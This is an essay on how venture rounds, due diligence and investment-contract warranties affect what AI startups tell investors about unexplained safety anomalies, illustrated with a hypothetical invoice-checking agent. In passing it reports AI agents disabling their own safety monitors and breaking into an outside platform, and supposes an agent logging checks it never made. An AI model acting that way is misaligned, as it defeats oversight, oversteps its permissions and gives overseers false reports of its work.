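# How Venture Financing Shapes What AI Startups Tell Boards and Investors About Safety Anomalies

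## Safety anomalies, venture rounds and who learns what

Many AI startups depend on venture capital, which is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. The money comes in rounds, months or years apart, and before each one the founders have to persuade investors that the product works and will sell. When engineers test the company's model, it occasionally does something they cannot explain, and the founders must decide what to tell their directors, current investors and prospective investors. Listed companies have to publish regular reports, but what a private company discloses depends mostly on contracts, custom and the founders' judgement. Some people therefore suspect that venture finance rewards founders for keeping quiet.

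### What a safety anomaly is

A safety anomaly is model behaviour in training, testing or use that bears on safety and whose cause or importance nobody yet knows. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had disabled or weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. The company could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

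Bugs, limitations and incidents are easier to report than safety anomalies. An ordinary bug is a software fault whose cause engineers can find and fix. In August 2025, a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers made its model, Claude, insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company traced the fault and rolled back the change. A known limitation is a weakness that the developer understands and tells users about. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it warned that the model had little information about events after September 2021. An incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, broken into something or acted outside its permitted limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards said it was building more isolated test environments with restricted internet access.

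These categories overlap. Claude's stray characters were also unexplained until somebody found the configuration that caused them. In the October case, an agent removed its own monitor, which arguably meant acting outside its limits, so the case was probably an incident. It was also an anomaly, because OpenAI knew what had happened but not why.

Governments have been working on similar definitions through the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an "incident" as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". An anomaly may not qualify even as a hazard, because people need some idea of what it is to judge whether it could plausibly cause harm.

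Safety anomalies are awkward to report. A founder can at least describe what happened in an incident, but reporting an anomaly means giving a count of odd results and admitting that nobody understands them, perhaps to an investor who is about to wire $40 million.

### How a venture-backed company raises money

A startup sells shares in rounds. A small seed round usually comes first, followed by the Series A, the Series B and later rounds. Each round has a newly negotiated share price and is meant to fund a year or two of growth. Investors in these rounds buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack.

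One such right is the liquidation preference, the amount investors must receive before founders and employees get anything when the company is sold or closes down. Suppose a fund pays $40 million for a fifth of a company, no other investor has a preference, and the fund may later take either its $40 million back or a fifth of the proceeds. If a buyer pays $50 million for the company, the fund takes $40 million and everyone else shares $10 million. At $200 million, the fund's two options are worth the same. Above that, the fund does better taking its fifth, so the preference no longer affects how the proceeds are divided.

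Most of the money belongs to the fund's limited partners, which are pension funds, other institutions and individuals. They get cash back when the startup exits, meaning that another company buys it or it lists its shares on a stock exchange. Holloway's *Understanding Venture Capital* says that the business model depends on the massive success of a few companies and can survive the failure of any one of them, and that investors push companies to grow very big, very quickly.

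Investors also negotiate for inside access to the company. The fund that leads a round often gets a board seat, and other investors may get an observer, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. A board is founder-controlled if founders hold or appoint the majority of its seats. Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process* (2024), a law firm guide, notes that a fund's nominee sits on the board as an individual and not as the fund's employee. But the nominee still works at the fund, so a board seat is probably the best source of information an investor can have.

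### Why a private company files no regular public reports

In the United States the duty to report to the public generally begins when a company sells shares in a registered public offering or lists them on an exchange. From then on, as the market regulator explains in SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), it must file annual and quarterly reports, plus a prompt report, often within four business days, of certain events such as a change of control or the departure of a director. (In May 2026 the regulator proposed to let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.)

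A company also falls under these rules once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, people below a set level of wealth or income). The count can leave out anyone who received shares under an employee pay plan, so a startup whose shareholders are thousands of employees and a few dozen funds can stay private indefinitely.

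The company files a short notice called Form D, which is due within 15 days of the first sale in a round. According to Gunderson Dettmer, the form contains information about the company, including certain executives and directors, and the size of the offering. It does not cover how the product behaves.

The federal rule against securities fraud still applies to private companies, as the law professor Elizabeth Pollman stresses in *Private Company Lies* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. But the shareholder class actions that enforce it against listed companies are largely absent from the private market.

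### From the pitch to the prospectus

Without public reports, investors rely on a few occasions to learn about the product. Each has a different audience, and the founder does not always decide what is discussed.

| Occasion | Who hears | Who decides what comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Outside funds, often dozens | The founders |
| Due diligence | The incoming investor and its lawyers | The investor, through its questions |
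| Contract | The investors buying shares in the round | Both sides' lawyers, through the wording |
| Board meeting | Directors and, for most of it, observers | Usually the chief executive |
| Investor update | Existing investors | The contract for the accounts, the founders for the rest |
| Next round | New funds, with existing investors looking on | The founders first, then the new investor |
| Listing prospectus | The regulator, then everyone | Securities law |

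**Pitch.** Finding an investor can take from three months to nine or more. Founders send investors a slide deck on the market, the business model, the team and the growth they expect. Gunderson Dettmer advises founders to include risk factors and other disclaimers, but acknowledges that the deck is meant to excite interest. Venture funds generally refuse to sign confidentiality agreements with early-stage companies. This gives founders a respectable reason to leave an unexplained test result out of the deck, since dozens of firms would see it, and some of them may back a competitor.

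**Due diligence** is the set of checks an investor makes before investing. The full legal version starts once both sides have signed a term sheet, a summary of the price and main terms. The investor's lawyers then send a long list of requests covering share records, corporate documents, contracts and other business information, and product leads may join calls to answer questions. Gunderson Dettmer describes how the company's side also considers what to redact and when to hand over information. If a problem surfaces, the investor can insist on a remedy before closing or accept a promise of one afterwards. Test logs will come up if somebody asks for them, and otherwise probably only if the company volunteers them.

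**Contract.** The lawyers draft the contract during the same weeks. In it, the company promises investors that certain statements of fact about itself are true. These statements are called warranties, or representations in American contracts, and a disclosure schedule lists the exceptions to them. The company prepares the schedule and, according to Gunderson Dettmer, often tries to limit how much it must disclose to save time and effort. At closing, the company's most senior executive certifies that the warranties are accurate as of that day, so a test result from the previous afternoon counts if a warranty covers it.

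At board meetings, directors can expect to hear more than any other investor representative. Observers normally get the same papers. But most American rounds start from the forms of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body, and under its *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) the company may withhold papers from observers, or ask them to leave, to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or highly confidential information. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells founders to be extremely careful about discussing potential liabilities in front of observers. A cautious chair would probably ask observers to leave before the board discussed an unexplained fault in the main product.

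**Investor update.** An information right is an investor's contractual right to receive specified reports after investing. Under the NVCA form, larger investors get annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts and a statement of shareholdings within 45 days of each quarter's end, and the annual budget. The form does not list product safety among the required reports. Larger investors may also inspect the books and question the officers, but the company does not have to create new documents for them and may withhold whatever it reasonably and in good faith considers confidential. Smaller investors can ask for little beyond the share count. Investors also waive their right under Delaware law to inspect company records.

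Many founders also write informal updates. Andy Shawber, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, advises them to point out big, unexpected changes that affect runway, the time left before the cash runs out. By that standard, an anomaly belongs in the update once it threatens to shorten the runway. Limited partners invest through the fund, and the NVCA form lets the fund pass them confidential information in the ordinary course of business but does not require it to.

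In the next round, the company pitches to new funds again, this time with help from its existing investors, who often steer it towards likely lead investors. Some of the existing investors sit on the board, so the outsiders who know most about the product may be the ones recommending it. A higher price in the new round also raises the paper value of their own holdings.

**Listing prospectus.** When a company prepares to list, the law requires it to describe the risks to investors. The regulator sees a draft first. Anthropic submitted its draft confidentially in June 2026, and its filing became public on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, Facebook's owner, according to *Anthropic's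 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The risks listed include AI systems taking harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Risk factors mostly describe what could happen, so a company can include such a warning without disclosing an odd test result that prompted it.

### InvoiceCo, an invented company

InvoiceCo is a hypothetical startup in a common position. It sells an AI agent that checks invoices for other businesses before they pay. The company is raising a $40 million Series B, and its founders hold three of the five board seats. Six weeks before the round closes, testers run the agent 1,000 times. In 6 of the runs, the agent records a check it did not make, and nobody knows why.

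Six in 1,000 is 0.6%, but the true rate is uncertain with so few cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%, assuming the test invoices resemble the ones customers send. A customer with 10,000 invoices a month could expect around 60 false records, with a range of about 20 to 130. Most would presumably do no damage because most invoices are correct, but customers buy the agent because some invoices are wrong.

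The cause may be an ordinary bug. Perhaps a lookup sometimes times out and the software writes the log entry anyway, which an engineer might fix within days. But the agent could also have learned in training that recording a check earns approval whether or not the check took place. That would be much harder to fix, and it would raise doubts about everything else the agent reports about its own work. For now, the false record is a safety anomaly, but if a customer has already paid a fraudulent invoice because of it, InvoiceCo has had an incident without noticing.

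For an early-stage deal, Gunderson Dettmer allows three to four weeks of due diligence and drafting after the term sheet if all goes quickly, and six or seven if it does not. A round of this size could well take longer. The finding therefore comes at a bad time, about when the term sheet is signed and the lawyers start asking questions. The founders made any claims about reliability in their pitch without knowing about it, and they have yet to answer the request list, write the disclosure schedule or sign the closing certificate.

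The board must also approve the sale of shares. At a meeting, the founders' three votes would normally be enough. Boards often approve by written consent instead, which has to be unanimous, as Gunderson Dettmer points out. Either of the other two directors could therefore force a meeting by declining to sign, but would see no reason to unless they had heard about the 6 runs.

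## What investors ask about safety before they invest

Whether InvoiceCo's new investor hears about the 6 false records depends first on what the investor asks. Most venture investors who answer surveys on the subject think careful AI companies will make more money, but few think their own firm can tell which companies are careful. The due diligence questions that investors and universities publish mostly concern problems the company already understands, and InvoiceCo does not yet understand the false records.

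### What investors report about themselves

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Reframe Venture, a network of funds and limited partners interested in responsible investment, surveyed 56 venture investors about AI and interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners at length. It worked with ImpactVC, a network of funds with social aims, and Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns to give people more control over their data. Fehlinger (2026) reports in *Pioneering VC Survey* that 73% of those surveyed expect companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices to do better financially. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, Oliver Nixon, who led the research, reports that only 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house and 14% rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", whereas 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance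 matters in general.

The sample is small. If all 56 investors answered every question, the three AI figures represent 41, 15 and 8 people. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26% for the 14% figure, and from about 60% to 83% for the 73% figure.

The sample was not random either. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) reports that the survey went to the Reframe community of 500 venture investors and the ImpactVC community of more than 700 members. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) invited readers to take part when 50 had responded and the organisers hoped for 100, but the final total was 56. Investors who fill in a questionnaire on responsible AI presumably care about it more than most, so the 73% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. It is harder to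 guess which way the 14% is off. These investors may know more than their peers, which would make the industry figure lower, or they may know enough to rate themselves more harshly, which would make it higher.

The sponsors also have an interest in the result. Reframe runs training courses on responsible AI and offers funds a due diligence tool, and Nixon's article recommends both. A finding that investors believe in responsible AI but do not know how to assess it suits such an organisation very well. Still, the 14% seems more believable than the 73%, because investors can easily agree that responsible companies prosper but have little to gain from criticising their own firms in an anonymous survey.

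Henry Philipson, who helps lead a Reframe programme for startups, writes in UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) that fewer than half of the funds surveyed include responsible AI in their due diligence at all. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that dozens of firms, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital Ventures, had already signed up to voluntary commitments on AI. The framework asked them to consider responsible AI during due diligence, and to audit and test for product safety. The commitment to consider responsible AI is easy to keep, and an outsider would find it hard to check whether a fund has done so.

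"Responsible AI" is also a broad term. It covers privacy, bias, security and whether people keep control over their work, and an investor could discuss all of these with InvoiceCo without the odd test result coming up.

### What is on the question lists

Published question lists are better evidence of what founders can expect, though a fund may ask more or less than it publishes. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, from the University of Tennessee, contains 81 questions, including three for a 15-minute call before full due diligence begins. Rebel Fund's *Due-Diligence Deep-Dive* is shorter and closer to marketing. The fund, which backs graduates of the startup school Y Combinator, compiled 25 questions from other people's blog posts and added advice on how to answer each one.

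| Main subject of the question | UT Ventures | Rebel Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour (performance, errors, safeguards) | 20 | 5 |
| Security | 19 | 2 |
| Architecture, staff and operations | 13 | 7 |
| Revenue, customers and competitors | 12 | 5 |
| Law, compliance and liability | 8 | 4 |
| Data | 7 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 81 | 25 |

These counts include each question once, though some fit more than one category. A question about who owns the training data, for example, concerns both data and intellectual property. Moving a few would not change the counts much. Model behaviour accounts for about a quarter of one list and a fifth of the other, but none of the 106 questions is about whether the company has seen its model do something it cannot explain.

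Several questions come close to covering the false records, but InvoiceCo's founders could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning the 6 runs. UT Ventures suggests asking whether customers have experienced errors in production. As far as the founders know, they haven't, because the false records turned up in a test. Another question is what the real-world error rate is and how the company measures it. If InvoiceCo counts only wrongly approved invoices, the rate will leave out a false record attached to a good invoice. A third question is about known failure modes, and a founder might sincerely feel that a problem nobody understands doesn't count as known yet. The question of whether an agent "acts unpredictably" applies only to ambiguous or out-of-scope requests, and these invoices may have been ordinary.

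UT Ventures puts a live, unscripted demonstration first, using inputs that the investor supplies on the spot. This is meant to catch companies whose "AI" is really people doing the work, and it does that well, but it is a poor way to catch a rare fault. At a fault rate of 6 in 1,000, a demonstration with 10 invoices has a 94% chance of showing no faults. An investor would need to run about 500 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing even one false record, and would then have to notice it, although a false record looks exactly like a true one.

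One item on the list could expose the fault, although it is meant to test whether the product is really automated. UT Ventures proposes that investors look at server logs or counts of the calls the software makes to other systems. In InvoiceCo's case, these might show 1,000 recorded checks but only 994 lookups. An investor checking whether humans were secretly doing the work would probably consider that an excellent result.

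Rebel Fund's list includes a question that sounds more promising: "What is your approach to AI safety and alignment?" (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.) The recommended answer covers safety measures, tests on unusual inputs, the handling of harmful outputs and a plan for incidents. Another question, about model failures, calls for a description of alerts, fallbacks and reviews. An investor can learn something from these answers, because a company with no process will struggle to invent one in a meeting. But a founder can prepare them from a web page, and they would be the same whether a recent test went well or badly.

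The Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool, which Reframe and its partners launched in late 2025 with support from the software company Zendesk, leaves more to the investor. Reframe Venture says it is meant to help a fund work out which questions to ask and where to look more closely, and is not a form to send to founders. Among the tool's themes, Project Liberty Institute lists blind spots, hidden technical debt (engineering shortcuts that will need fixing later), dependence on suppliers and the origin of data. An investor who pressed hard on blind spots might well find out about the 6 runs. But only 14% of respondents rated their firm's assessment of AI risk as good, so it is doubtful how many would know what to press on.

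Another list, the unsigned spreadsheet *Dual Use*, is for startups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Seven of its 81 entries come under AI, data and analytics, and they cover training data, secure software, misinformation, bias, human oversight, permits for surveillance technology and online harm in virtual reality. None of them covers unexplained machine behaviour either, although this is the list where one would most expect questions about it.

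The gap probably exists because people write these lists after something has gone wrong, and they include what went wrong. UT Ventures names the scandals behind its section on fake automation, such as Builder.ai and its 700 engineers. No startup has yet become famous for closing a funding round without disclosing a safety anomaly.

### How long investors look, and whom they trust

A list of questions is only useful to investors who have time to go through it. The usual reference for how long investors take is a survey of nearly 900 venture investors that Paul Gompers and colleagues published in 2020. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) reports that these investors spent an average of 118 hours on each investment, called ten references and took 83 days to close. They looked at about 100 companies for every one they backed. When asked what creates the most value in their work, 49%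 said choosing the right companies, 27% said helping them afterwards and 23% said finding them.

Investors choose companies largely on the team, the technology and the size of the market. In an older study of 42 investments, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that investors' first assessments of management, strategy and competition were somewhat related to how the companies later performed, which suggests that their judgement is worth something. The 118 hours of due diligence is a serious effort, but it has to cover the founders' past, the market, the accounts, the contracts and the share register, and reviewing a set of test logs would take time from all of these.

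The law professors Aran and Packin argue that the figures are out of date. New kinds of investor, such as hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, brought more money into the market and were less patient. Tiger Global, a hedge fund, sometimes finished its due diligence in days. Investors made fewer reference calls or none, and increasingly skipped background checks. The share of deals in which investors required a formal legal opinion fell from about three-quarters to about half in three years. Much of this evidence dates from the boom around 2021, and Aran and Packin expect checks to become more thorough when the market cools.

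The venture market had not cooled by early 2026, at least for the largest deals. PitchBook (2026) counted $267.2 billion of American venture deals in the first quarter, more than in any full year except 2021 and 2025. Without the five largest deals, the total falls by 73%, to roughly $72 billion. A company like InvoiceCo, raising $40 million, may therefore face investors who are in much less of a hurry than the headlines suggest.

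When time is short, investors rely on proxy due diligence, which means trusting a company because reputable investors have already backed it instead of checking it themselves. The phrase goes back to Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, who warned in 2016 that newcomers were relying on famous names on the shareholder list in this way. Aran and Packin, writing after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had many famous investors, see it as a collective action problem. Every fund would benefit if somebody checked thoroughly, but each would rather somebody else spent the time and annoyed the founder.

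Annoying founders matters because good founders can choose among investors. When money is plentiful, funds compete on more than price, and a reputation for being founder-friendly gets them into the next deal. Investors build the relationship by talking to founders about their vision, and they put it at risk by asking hard questions about accounts and governance.

A fund might accept this because missing one big success can cost it more than many failed investments. Aran and Packin cite data in which about 6% of investments bring in 60% or more of the returns. If a fund makes 33 equal investments and triples its money overall, two companies would account for 60% of the proceeds, each returning about 30 times the amount invested in it. Missing one of them would cost the fund about as much as 29 investments that go to zero.

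The average investment in this fund earns a profit of twice the amount invested. If hard questions drive away 5% of founders and the fund doesn't replace them, it loses an average of a tenth of the amount invested per deal. To recover that, the questions must prevent a total loss in at least one deal in ten. This assumes that the founders who leave are no worse than the rest. If those with something to hide are the most likely to leave, the questions cost less than this and may cost nothing.

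Asking about model behaviour is also less insulting to a founder than asking to see bank statements. Many technical founders enjoy talking about strange things their systems do, so an investor who asks may come across as interested rather than suspicious. Wanting to appear founder-friendly therefore seems a weaker excuse for not asking about safety anomalies than for not checking for fraud.

Proxy due diligence has a further weakness when the product is an AI model. Suppose a respected fund led InvoiceCo's previous round 18 months ago and checked everything it could about the agent at the time. InvoiceCo has probably changed the underlying model since, perhaps more than once, and the 6 false records date from this month. A new investor who relies on the earlier fund's reputation is relying on an inspection of an older version of the agent.

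Software may make checking faster. Vlad Tislenko, a partner at the venture firm SMRK, has built a tool that uses ten AI agents to verify founders' claims and look for risks. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) reports that it cuts hours of work to ten minutes. The tool should help with claims about revenue or customers, but it would not obviously help with the 6 runs, because InvoiceCo has made no claim about them.

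### Pressure from limited partners

Venture funds' own investors, known as limited partners, could insist that funds ask better questions. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports on a survey of American and European limited partners. In the survey, 75% regarded failure to deal with the harmful side effects of data and AI technology as a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19% felt they had the expertise to develop their own approach to the problem, and 88% were interested in having specific questions to put to funds. Large public investors such as the European Investment Fund and BPI France voiced similar worries at meetings around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*.

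Some venture funds now face questions about AI risk from their own investors, known as limited partners. In the Reframe survey, about half of the venture investors expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised money. Nixon writes in ImpactAlpha that American limited partners have begun to ask directly about AI risk management, partly because federal regulation is patchy. In Europe, the pressure was already high and has not noticeably grown.

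Investors' questions about safety are mostly undemanding. Reframe Venture advised limited partners to start with simple questions such as "how do you think about responsible AI", which a fund can answer at length without having seen any test results. Pandian and Dunbar, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, suspected that most checks on venture funds' environmental and social practices were "light touch" where they happened at all, and launched a standard questionnaire to improve them. To find out what a fund does in practice, a limited partner could ask in how many of its last ten AI deals it had looked at raw test results.

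Limited partners also have little leverage over fund managers. The agreements they sign usually excuse managers for honest mistakes, and Aran and Packin find that limited partners seldom sue over poor due diligence. Funds that have done well tend to get into the best deals again, so limited partners are presumably reluctant to damage their relationships with those funds.

### What investors can say in their defence

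Investors have a reasonable argument for not asking more about safety. A very young company has little to inspect. In early rounds, investors mainly check who owns the shares, whether the founders have reasons to stay and whether the company owns its inventions. The product may be a prototype built on a model that the founders will replace within months, so a careful study of its quirks would soon be useless. This argument is convincing for a seed round but much less so for InvoiceCo, which has customers, a finished product and stored results from a test of 1,000 runs.

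Funds also spread their risk across many companies, and limited partners spread theirs by investing in several funds. Aran and Packin accept that skimping on due diligence can be the best policy for a fund and its investors, but they object that other people bear some of the losses. If InvoiceCo's agent approves fraudulent invoices, the fund loses at most one of its 33 stakes, but a customer may lose a year's profit. Whether a fund ought to care about the customer's loss is a question of ethics or policy that portfolio arithmetic can't settle.

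The best argument for relying on customers rather than investors to check products is that large customers already do it. They have real invoices and their own auditors, and they only need to find out whether the agent works for them. Nixon reports that procurement departments now expect reliable systems and clear handling of data before they buy, which gives a startup a commercial reason to fix faults whatever its investors ask. For many kinds of fault, customers are surely better inspectors than investors.

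The argument is weaker for rare and invisible faults. A customer who tries InvoiceCo's agent on 100 invoices has a 55% chance of getting no false record. If one occurs, the customer will find it only by comparing the agent's records with what the agent did, and few buyers would think to do that. Venture backing may also lead customers to check less. Aran and Packin point out that employees, customers and suppliers treat it as a sign that somebody has looked at the company carefully. The fund may then be relying on customers to find faults that they assume it has already ruled out.

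### Five questions that would reach InvoiceCo's anomaly

Each of these questions takes at most a few minutes to ask. An awkward answer does not prove that a founder is hiding something, and a founder who has not heard about the test will give a wrong answer in good faith, so investors ask to see records and talk with an engineer.

1. *What has your model done in the past six months, in tests or in use, that nobody on your team can explain?* An honest founder would describe the 6 runs, offer a theory or two and say when the engineers expect to know more. An evasive one might say that all language models hallucinate now and then and that the company has guardrails for it. That is an answer about language models in general, and the investor asked about this one.

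2. *Where do your engineers write down odd results, and may we see the entries that are still open?* "The team is very close to the product and would flag anything serious" means that somebody else has already decided what counts as serious. An empty list deserves a second look as well if the company runs thousands of tests.

3. *When the agent records a check, how do you know that the check took place?* The investor should hope to hear that InvoiceCo compares the records with the server logs, and how many did not match. The answer to watch for is "more than 99% of our runs complete without a problem." It is perfectly true, since 994 out of 1,000 did.

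4. *Can we have the raw results of your last three rounds of testing, including the number of runs?* A founder may reply that the product passed its internal evaluation and that a summary is on its way. The company set the pass mark, though, and 6 failures in 1,000 may be comfortably inside it. Sometimes the data really does need tidying up first, so it is worth asking for a date before closing.

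5. *What would you want to understand better before a large customer relied on this?* This one is for the engineer who runs the tests, preferably without the founders in the room. If a founder answers on the engineer's behalf, the investor has learned something. The same goes for "nothing material", a lawyer's phrase for nothing that a reasonable investor would consider important, which is an odd thing to hear from a test engineer who has not been coached. The investor should put the question again in the last days before closing, because the company will have gone on testing in the meantime.

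## What the investment contract and the law make a startup disclose

Even if no investor asks about odd test results, InvoiceCo's founders may have to mention the 6 false records when the company signs the investment contract. The standard American contract contains about thirty warranties. None is about how the company's own AI behaves, though a few general ones might cover the false records. The law against securities fraud limits what the founders can say about the agent, but mostly doesn't require them to disclose anything.

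### The American model contract

The standard contract is NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement*, which lawyers adapt for later rounds. The October 2024 edition contains an optional warranty on generative AI, in which the company promises that it uses generative AI tools in line with their licences and the law, and that it has kept trade secrets and sensitive personal data out of any tool that trains on user input. The company also promises that it has not used generative AI to develop important intellectual property in a way it believes would weaken its ownership. Investors care about ownership because content without a human author may not qualify for copyright, as Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* explains.

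These promises all cover a company's use of AI, so a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot could give the same warranty. InvoiceCo could sign it truthfully even on the day its testers found the false records.

The trade body has revised the contract once since then, in an edition announced on 2 October 2025 (NVCA, 2025). NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page still lists that edition as the latest. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes the main changes in *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), and none of them concerns model behaviour. The company now gives warranties about American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology and on foreign access to bulk personal data, and a warranty about a tax break for investors in small companies reflects a new law. Orrick's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's guide for German startups, still quotes the 2024 wording of the AI warranty.

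One of the 2025 changes could affect InvoiceCo indirectly. The contract now has standard language for paying in instalments, with later payments due only when the company reaches agreed milestones. Foley & Lardner report that such deals are spreading from drug development to younger technology companies. Under the 2024 wording, the warranties must be true again, in all material respects, at each later closing. If InvoiceCo received $20 million now and $20 million on launching a new version of the agent, its chief executive would have to certify the warranties twice. By the second closing, the engineers would probably know what caused the false records, but the founders would also need a successful launch for the company to receive the second $20 million.

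An optional warranty for life sciences companies, such as drug makers, is much more relevant. The company promises that it runs its tests and trials to accepted scientific standards, and that the results it has given investors are accurate and complete in all material respects. If InvoiceCo made the same promise about its AI tests, a summary that left out the 6 runs would probably breach it, but giving investors no test results at all would not. Even so, the clause shows that lawyers can write a workable warranty about test data when investors want one.

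### General clauses that might cover the false records

The clause most likely to require disclosure is headed "Changes". In it, the company promises that nothing has happened since its last balance sheet that could reasonably be expected to have a "material adverse effect" on its business, assets, liabilities, finances or results. Whether the false records qualify depends on their cause. A timeout that an engineer can fix in days does not qualify, but the clause probably applies if the agent has learned to fake checks and InvoiceCo's largest customer would leave on hearing about it.

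The founders' lawyer could reply that if the fault has been in the agent all year, it is not a change since the balance sheet, and only its discovery is new. The lawyer could also argue that the clause excludes events that affect the whole industry, and that everyone who builds on language models has trouble with invented output. The definition also omits the company's "prospects", which some contracts include, so a fault that has not yet cost InvoiceCo any money may not count. Delaware courts, whose law the model contract suggests, have made such effects hard to prove in merger disputes and generally look for damage that lasts years rather than months. But "could reasonably be expected" is fairly loose wording, and the founders cannot rule out the bad explanation, so a cautious lawyer would tell them to disclose.

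A clause on contracts, in which the company promises that it is not in material default under its important agreements, might also apply. If InvoiceCo has promised a customer in writing that it checks every invoice, and the agent skips some in live use, the warranty to investors may be untrue. The founders would not know, because so far they have only looked at a test.

The company also promises that the minute books it has shown investors contain the minutes of all board meetings. If the founders tell the board about the false records and this goes into the minutes, the new investor's lawyers can read it. This gives founders a reason to keep the subject off the agenda until the money arrives.

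The list ends with a general disclosure warranty, which is narrower than it looks. The company promises that it has made available all the information the investors have requested. It also promises that the contract and the closing certificates contain no untrue statement of a material fact and, to the company's knowledge, omit nothing needed to keep their statements from being misleading. In return, the investors acknowledge that they have neither received nor requested the kind of document companies customarily give buyers of securities.

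What the company must disclose under the warranty therefore depends heavily on what the investor asks for. If the fund asks for the raw results of the last three rounds of testing and InvoiceCo leaves out the latest, the company breaches the warranty. The same omission matters without a request only if it makes something in the contract or certificates misleading, and the standard contract contains no statement about the agent's reliability. The warranty does not cover the pitch deck, because that is a separate document. Where the warranty applies, investors may find it easier to use than fraud law because they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, as NVCA points out in a note to the clause.

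### What the company knows, and how it makes exceptions

Companies often try to limit a warranty with a knowledge qualifier, such as "to the Company's knowledge", which makes them responsible only for what certain people knew. Without one, the company bears the whole risk that a statement is wrong, even if nobody could have known. In the NVCA contract, those people are the chief executive, the president, the finance chief and anyone else who reports directly to the board or the chief executive. Their knowledge includes what they would have learned by investigating reasonably and doing their jobs properly.

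The person who ran InvoiceCo's test is probably too junior to count, but the head of engineering probably counts, and a competent one would read the test reports. Claiming not to have been told is therefore a weak defence at a company of this size.

An entry in the disclosure schedule applies to the warranty it sits under, and to others only if its relevance to them is readily apparent. InvoiceCo could write: "In a recent test of 1,000 runs, the agent recorded 6 checks that it had not made. The cause is unknown." The investor would then know about the problem before paying, and would find it very hard to claim later that the company had hidden it.

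Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) suggests that founders may do better to spend their time disclosing exceptions to AI warranties than negotiating the warranties away. A founder who discloses a problem appears to have thought about the risks, while one who refuses to give the warranty may appear not to have looked. The advice is sensible, but InvoiceCo would have trouble following it in an American deal, because no warranty obviously calls for the entry and a lawyer trying to keep the schedule short may well ask why it is included.

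According to NVCA's notes, warranties in venture deals exist to give investors the best available information, and investors do not expect to sue over good-faith statements that turn out to be wrong. An investor that sues the company also bears part of the loss. If a fund owns a fifth of InvoiceCo and wins $8 million from it, the fund's shares lose about $1.6 million in value, and the company has $8 million less to spend on fixing the agent. The warranties matter most before closing, when somebody has to decide what goes in the schedule.

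### The British model contract

A British model contract deals with AI much more directly. UK Private Capital, the trade body formerly called the BVCA, added AI warranties to the February 2025 edition of its *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025). According to Orrick, which took part in the drafting group, the warranties cover every kind of AI and machine learning. The company promises that its AI systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results, pose a risk or cause harm. It also promises to have governance policies and to be able to explain the AI's decisions in terms a person can read.

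InvoiceCo could not honestly sign this. A record of a check that never took place is an inaccurate result, whatever caused it. The founders would have to disclose the 6 runs, negotiate narrower wording, or sign a statement they knew to be false.

The obvious objection is that no AI company could sign it without an exception, because every language model gets things wrong. Every company will therefore add that its system "may sometimes produce inaccurate output". That would be true of all of them, and InvoiceCo's investor would learn nothing from it about the false records.

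The British drafters seem to have wanted more than that. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *BVCA remodels its investment documents* reports that the trade body meant the warranties to "generate a detailed disclosure process to fully inform the investors". The company cannot treat everything in its data room, the online folder of documents it opens to investors, as disclosed. InvoiceCo could not protect itself by uploading 1,000 log files and leaving the investor to find the 6 that mattered. A vague exception might still get through if the investor's lawyers did not object.

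Knowledge qualifiers are optional in the British contract, and the 2025 edition changed how they work. Under the 2023 wording, the company was also responsible for what named people should have known if they did their jobs properly. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* (2025) explains that the drafters replaced this with a requirement to make reasonable enquiries of certain individuals. The investor's lawyers should therefore check carefully who is named, because if the head of testing is included, the company will find it hard to claim it was unaware of the 6 runs.

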